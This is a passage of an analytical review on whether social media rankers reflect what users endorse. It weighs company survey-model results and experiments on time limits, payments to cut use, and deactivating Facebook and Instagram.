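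Meta reports that its new model correctly predicts whether a video matches a person's interests for about 71.5% of surveyed videos, up from about 59.5% for its older rule of thumb. Of the videos the new model predicts will match, 63.2% do, and it finds 66.1% of those that match. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos counted as a match, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The correlation between predictions and survey answers rose from roughly 0.14 to 0.41.

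The new model uses engagement predictions, so its results are also evidence about engagement. Likes and watch time seem to contain a fair amount of information about what people will say interests them, if surveys are used to decide how to combine these signals. But Meta also added new features to the model and doesn't report how well it would do without them.

To rank videos, a model has to tell apart videos shown to the same person, which is harder than telling people apart. Yu and colleagues report that, given one video that got an "I don't like it" and one that didn't, their basic model scores the disliked one higher 74% of the time. Some of that success may come from identifying users who complain a lot, since the model's most important inputs were language, region and device, all of which describe the user. Hardly anyone answers several surveys, so the researchers couldn't use survey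 answers to test the model person by person. They instead tested it on whether a user had liked, shared or saved a video, which are engagement signals, although the model is meant to capture what engagement misses.

### What the questions measure

A survey answer may be no more considered than a like. Kuaishou shows "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and people answer with one tap. Li and colleagues regard this immediacy as a strength because they want to capture how the experience feels, but it is a weakness for finding out what users endorse on reflection. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so the survey collects no answers from people who swipe away at once.

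Survey wording also matters. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" sets a low bar and that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", presumably to spread the answers out.

Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. There may be good reasons to demote misinformation, but answers to a question chosen for that purpose aren't independent evidence that users want it demoted.

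Companies can also choose a question because it predicts retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions about videos on a large platform. The questions were whether the video was worth the person's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. Each question had about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries.

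They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using past behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding answers to the third question raised this to 83%. Adding answers to the other two questions, including "worth your time", made no significant difference. "Worth your time" is surely the closest of the three to asking whether someone endorses what they just did, so this result is a reason to doubt that retention measures endorsement. It isn't a strong reason, though, because an opinion of one video may have little to do with whether a person opens the app the next day.

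Habit may also explain the third question's success. Someone who opens an app every morning knows they will be back, and may tick "very likely" regardless of what they have just watched. If so, the answer partly measures habit, which is what makes retention an unreliable guide to welfare.

### What happened when platforms used the predictions

As of 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey predictions improves retention. Participants from several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention and that others didn't. Companies have since published more results. The table shows how each change to a ranker affected users, in percent.

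| | Users' ratings and complaints | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | "Inappropriate" answers −0.58, dislikes −0.81 | | +0.01 |
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | High ratings +5.4, low ratings −6.84 | Total +5.2 | "Improved" |
| Kuaishou, two settings (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" +0.93 and +0.53 | Watch time +0.56 and +0.46 | +0.04 in both |
| Unnamed video feed (Bakhshi and colleagues) | "Not interested" −2.6 | Like rate +0.17 | Sessions +0.03 |

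The TikTok row compares a better survey model with an earlier one, so it doesn't show the full effect of using surveys. Bakhshi and colleagues describe their results both as percentages and as percentage points. Percentages make more sense for a count such as sessions. If that is what they meant, someone who would otherwise have opened the app 50 times during the two-week test opened it 50.015 times. That is an increase of 0.03%, and the margin of error, ±0.026%, is nearly as large. Changes this small can still be worth money to a company with billions of users, but they are weak evidence of how much better off any user is.

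Ratings and engagement rose together in every test that reported both. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with news articles, by contrast, recommending what people ideally wanted to read cut clicks by nearly a quarter. One likely reason for the difference is that the companies asked about satisfaction and interest, which are closer to what people enjoy than to what they aspire to. Someone who would ideally read about personal finance can truthfully say that a video of a dog on a skateboard matches their interests.

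Another reason is that companies choose how much weight to give the predictions. Meta gives videos with a high predicted interest only a "modest boost". Bakhshi and colleagues promote a video only if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, demote it only if the chance is below 0.38, and otherwise leave it alone. A team that can adjust these weights and thresholds will naturally settle on values that don't reduce engagement. The results show that the old rankers had missed some easy improvements, but none of these tests examined whether engagement and stated wishes would still agree if the survey term dominated the formula.

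Ratings should rise when a ranker optimizes for them, so Meta's result would be more convincing if users had also given better answers to a question the ranker wasn't trained on. TikTok's fall in dislikes is closer to an independent check. So is an older Facebook test that ranked posts partly by the predicted chance that someone would dismiss or dislike them. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In another Facebook test, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days.

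Meta says that ranking by people's interests improved retention, while Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, found that survey answers about those interests didn't help predict it. Both findings can be true because liking one video is a weak predictor of whether someone returns the next day, but a feed that is slightly better for weeks could still bring people back more often.

### Satisfaction and well-being barely move

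Improvements in ranking seldom show up in what people say about the platform as a whole, or about their lives, though they eventually should if better ranking makes people better off. Two platforms told the workshop that they track users' overall satisfaction in experiments, and participants agreed that most ranking changes have too little effect on it to detect. In 2018, Facebook changed its formula to favour "meaningful social interactions", a very large change by the industry's standards. This raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Effects on other measures of satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant.

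Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had that change with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 SD. This is fairly strong evidence that the change had little effect on the average respondent's well-being. However, both feeds ranked posts by predicted engagement, with different weights, so the comparison did not test a feed designed around what people endorse.

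For most experiments, finding no effect is less informative. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD. An average effect of 0.01 SD could mean that nobody notices anything, or that one user in 20 experiences an effect of 0.2 SD and everyone else experiences none. Those affected might be, for example, people with an eating disorder whose feeds are full of diet videos. Several platforms told the workshop that they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, although others rarely do.

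Experiments on individual users also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 election study therefore couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post. If a new formula led politicians or newspapers to write differently, people in both groups would see the change, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

Platform changes do affect narrower outcomes. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, though general well-being stayed the same. One participant said that "a narrow scope works", meaning that a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but will struggle to make them happier in general. That seems plausible for anything that takes up a small part of a person's life. It also means that a ranking change can be an improvement and still leave well-being scores unchanged.

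### Which results become public

Nearly all of the survey results above come from companies describing systems they decided to keep. In the published papers, the companies have a further reason to report good results, since the papers are meant to show that a method works. Li and colleagues report 11 measures in each of two settings. All 22 results are improvements, and none has a margin of error. Meta doesn't give a number for its gain in retention or explain what "total user engagement" includes. None of these publications covers the survey models that workshop participants said had no connection with retention. It is therefore reasonable to believe that survey predictions can improve a feed, but not that a typical attempt does as well as the published ones.

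Leaked documents are biased in a different way, because employees and journalists tend to pass on what seems important or embarrassing. We therefore hear about the quality terms that mattered and probably not about those that made no difference after two years. Cunningham and colleagues also state a view at the start, that signals other than engagement have much unrealized potential. Their report that satisfaction hardly ever moves is more credible because it doesn't help their case.

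The 2020 election experiments are the main exception. Academics worked on them with Meta's staff and published the results even when they found no effect. For example, they had predicted that a chronological feed would leave people knowing less about the campaign, but it didn't. No company has published a comparable experiment that ranks one group's feed mainly by their own survey answers for a year, then asks that group and a control group whether they are glad of the time they spent.

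## Experiments on limiting or quitting social media

Outside researchers can offer people a way to use social media less and see whether they accept, whereas only a platform can rank its feed differently for a year. If people pay to limit their own use, some of the clicks and watch time that rankers are trained on come from use that people don't endorse. Asking people who cut down or quit how they feel afterwards also provides evidence about welfare.

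### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their combined use averaged 153 minutes a day. The paper counts all of this as social media use, although people also use browsers for things like banking.

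The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, so some people got both and some got neither:

- A quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They heard about this bonus three weeks before it began.
- Another random draw gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit could extend it, usually after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Nobody had to set a limit or earned anything by setting one.

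During the bonus period, people who could earn the bonus used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than those who couldn't, a drop of 39%. The gap was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using these apps now therefore seems to make people use them more later, which economists call habit formation.

Someone may be glad to have got into the habit of checking a sister's photos every evening. Going by the two later figures, the effect of the bonus halved about once a month. Agarwal and colleagues' method would probably count a habit that fades this slowly as utility.

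The limits are better evidence about endorsement. They reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 89% of people with the feature set a limit low enough to affect their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks of the experiment. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, though 42% wouldn't give up any money.

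People without the bonus or the limits also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered a reward for accurate predictions. Some people apparently don't foresee how much they will use these apps.

Participants were probably more likely to set limits than people outside the experiment would be. The surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and only 5% had reported using any such app beforehand. Allcott and colleagues reply that people who were only trying to please the researchers, or trying out a novelty, would have stopped using the limits within 12 weeks. But people spent much of the time they saved on other apps, whose use rose by 12 minutes a day, and they may not endorse that use either.

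### How 24 minutes becomes 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. People have a self-control problem, in their sense, when they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. In their model, people using an app act as if each hour were worth a little more than they thought beforehand, and this extra value is called temptation. Accumulated past use also makes present use more attractive in the model.

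For the main estimate, the calculation comes down to four steps.

1. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model assumes that they removed all temptation, so this is its immediate effect.
2. The bonus shows how a change in use carries over. A reduction of 55.9 minutes a day led to a reduction of 19.2 in the next three weeks and 12.3 in the three after that. Each minute cut therefore led to later cuts of 0.34 and 0.22 minutes.
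3. The model assumes that the carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate, so each later figure is 64% of the one before.
4. If temptation disappeared for good, these carry-overs would accumulate:

long-run effect = 24.3 × (1 + 0.34 + 0.22 + 0.14 + …) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the 153 minutes that people used at the start gives 31%.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from the habit terms, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt them. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, reaching about 41 minutes a day in the last three weeks. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments. Until this is resolved, the 31% reduction remains a projection,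 unlike the 16% reduction that the experiment measured.

But the limits probably didn't remove all temptation, because people often extended them. Without extensions, the limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. In an online appendix, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recalculate the figure under other assumptions. The table shows some of the results. The share in the first row is based on the control group's use, and the other shares are based on the 153-minute average.

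| How the effect is estimated | Minutes a day | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of limits over 12 weeks, without the model | 22 | 16% |
| Main estimate | 48 | 31% |
| Allowing for people switching to other devices | 57 | 38% |
| Using what people would give up to receive the bonus | 71 | 46% |
| Assuming that limits removed only part of the temptation | 123 | 80% |

To work out how much temptation remained, the last estimate uses people's reports of how much they would ideally cut. The main estimate also has a wide margin of error, from 34 to 75 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that people would choose in advance to use these apps less, but the figure of "about a third" is rough.

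All of these estimates assume that the choice made in advance is the right one. Suppose a user sets a limit of 30 minutes on Monday and extends it on Tuesday because a friend has posted pictures of her new baby. The model may count the extra time as a self-control problem, even though the user didn't know on Monday that there would be pictures to see.

The researchers randomly varied how long people had to wait before extending a limit, which could help to separate these cases. If temptation passes quickly, even a two-minute wait should stop many extensions, while someone who wants to see the baby will wait. Comparing the waiting times would also test more directly whether people are acting on impulse. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that they are analysing these data in separate work.

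People vary widely around this average. The brief estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%, including 13% for whom they add over 100 minutes. The 32% would account for at least half of all the excess minutes. Since heavy users also produce more of the data that rankers learn from, self-control problems could affect a larger share of a platform's data than of its users.

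### What the excess use costs people

Allcott and colleagues estimate temptation in dollars by comparing the two treatments. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by 24 minutes, so a payment of about $1.09 an hour should have the same effect as the limits. In the model, this means that people overvalue each hour by $1.09 while they are using the apps.

The first excess minute is worth almost as much as the person's time, and the last is worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss per excess hour is about half of that. This gives a loss of $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits.

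The 2026 brief scales this up to about $20 billion a year for American social media users. It also cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. People can therefore use a platform more than they want to and still be better off for having it.

Using the apps less had small effects on reported well-being. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, and the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

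### Quitting for several weeks

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then paid a random group of the willing users to do it. Only people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day could take part, according to Stanford Magazine's *What If You Unfriended Facebook*.

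Participants were paid $102 to deactivate Facebook, according to the blog post *Effects of social media on well-being* (2020). Deactivation reduced their Facebook use by about an hour a day for 27 days, so they received about $3.80 for each hour they gave up. No one who accepted required more than this, and some would have done it for less.

People who deactivated Facebook spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also became less politically polarized but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they still used Facebook much less than before.

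After people had deactivated Facebook, the payment they would need to deactivate it again was 14% lower, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media*. They may have learned that they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or lost some of the habit of using it. Either way, the payment someone demands to give up a platform they use every day may overstate what they would lose. But most of the original value remained after the 14% fall.

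People need payment to quit Facebook even though quitting makes them feel better. One explanation is that they use Facebook on impulse or out of habit. Another is that they care about things a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure. Someone might accept being slightly less cheerful to know what is happening in the country, and people who quit did lose some of that knowledge.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users took part, according to Northeastern University. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control groups did so for only the first week.

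Quitting Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Both effects are in the same direction as the 2018 result but somewhat smaller, though the two indexes differ. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The benefits may therefore be larger for these groups and small or absent for others, but the subgroup results need confirmation.

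*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), a separate paper on the 2020 study's political outcomes, reports that quitting Facebook reduced people's knowledge of general news, as in 2018, and may also have made them less likely to believe misinformation.

Both experiments took place just before national elections, when feeds probably contain more politics than usual, so a break may be more pleasant then than at other times.

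### Deliberate use that leaves people worse off

People may also keep using a platform because everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The usual way to value a platform is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give up their account while everyone else keeps using the platform. By this measure, both platforms made students better off.

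However, people value their accounts partly because quitting would leave them out, which would not happen if nobody used the platform. When the researchers took this into account, the value of both platforms became negative. On average, students wanted payment to quit alone but would have been willing to pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and found that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer that it did not exist.

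An invented example shows how this can happen without impulsive behaviour. A student gets $30 of enjoyment a month from an app, but the time she spends on it would be worth $40 elsewhere. If her friends use the app and she doesn't, she misses plans and jokes, a loss equivalent to $25.

| | Her friends use the app | Nobody uses the app |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | 30 − 40 = −$10 | |
| She doesn't | −$25 | $0 |

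Suppose a student loses $10 a month by using an app that her friends use, but would lose $25 a month if she alone quit. She is right to keep using it and would need at least $15 a month to quit alone, yet she would pay up to $10 a month for everyone to quit. For 100 such students, the usual measure would put the app's value at $1,500 a month, even though together they would be $1,000 a month better off without it.

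This student has thought about her choice and would make it again tomorrow. She has no reason to set a time limit on the app, and she returns every day, so neither demand for limits nor retention would reveal the problem. A study that paid her to deactivate wouldn't detect it either, because her friends would still be using the app. People can therefore have low welfare even when they aren't acting impulsively.

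The two problems can also make each other worse. The 2026 brief points out that if one person's excess use makes a platform more attractive to friends, those friends will use it more too, and habit will then keep their use high. None of the estimates of self-control problems includes this effect.

People can prefer that a platform didn't exist without being in this kind of trap, though. Some students may be happy with their own use of TikTok but think it is bad for society, as many people in Rathje and colleagues' survey thought divisive content was.

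### How much of this is due to ranking

The researchers in these experiments changed how much people used a platform, or whether they used it at all, but not how its feed was ranked. Their results therefore can't show how much of the unwanted use is due to ranking. People might scroll for too long because the ranker shows them posts they can't resist, but notifications, boredom or a phone by the bed could have the same effect.

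The nine kinds of app that participants in the time-limit experiment most wanted to use less included games, video streaming and messaging, as well as ranked feeds. Messaging apps mostly show messages in the order they arrive, so people can evidently regret time spent on an app that doesn't rank content by engagement. More participants also said they watched too much television than too little, even though a television channel shows everyone the same programmes.

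The length of videos may also matter. *Just One More Clip*, an economics paper, argues that short videos worsen self-control problems because each one ends before the temptation to keep watching has passed. A person who has just finished a half-hour programme may be bored by then, while someone choosing whether to watch another 20-second clip is still enjoying the last one. A chronological feed of short clips would have this problem too. Short videos have become far more common since 2020, so the size of the problem may have changed.

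Researchers could isolate the effect of ranking by randomly assigning people to an engagement-based or a chronological feed and offering half of each group the same time limits. If ranking causes much of the unwanted use, the limits should reduce time on the chronological feed by a smaller percentage than time on the engagement-based feed.

A ranker can also learn from unwanted use that it did nothing to cause. Whether this distorts the feed depends on what people look at during that use. Suppose that 31 of every 100 minutes are unwanted, and that celebrity gossip takes up 20% of the other 69. If gossip also takes up 20% of the unwanted minutes, its share of all viewing is still 20%. If it takes up 60% of them, its share rises to about 32%, and a ranker trained on watch time will overestimate how much gossip people want.

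We can't tell from the time-limit experiment which is closer to the truth, because the researchers' app recorded which apps people had open but not what they looked at. If participants set time limits and also used a browser extension that records posts, researchers could compare what people looked at before and after reaching their limits. Comparing similar times of day would help them avoid mistaking ordinary late-night tastes for a loss of self-control.
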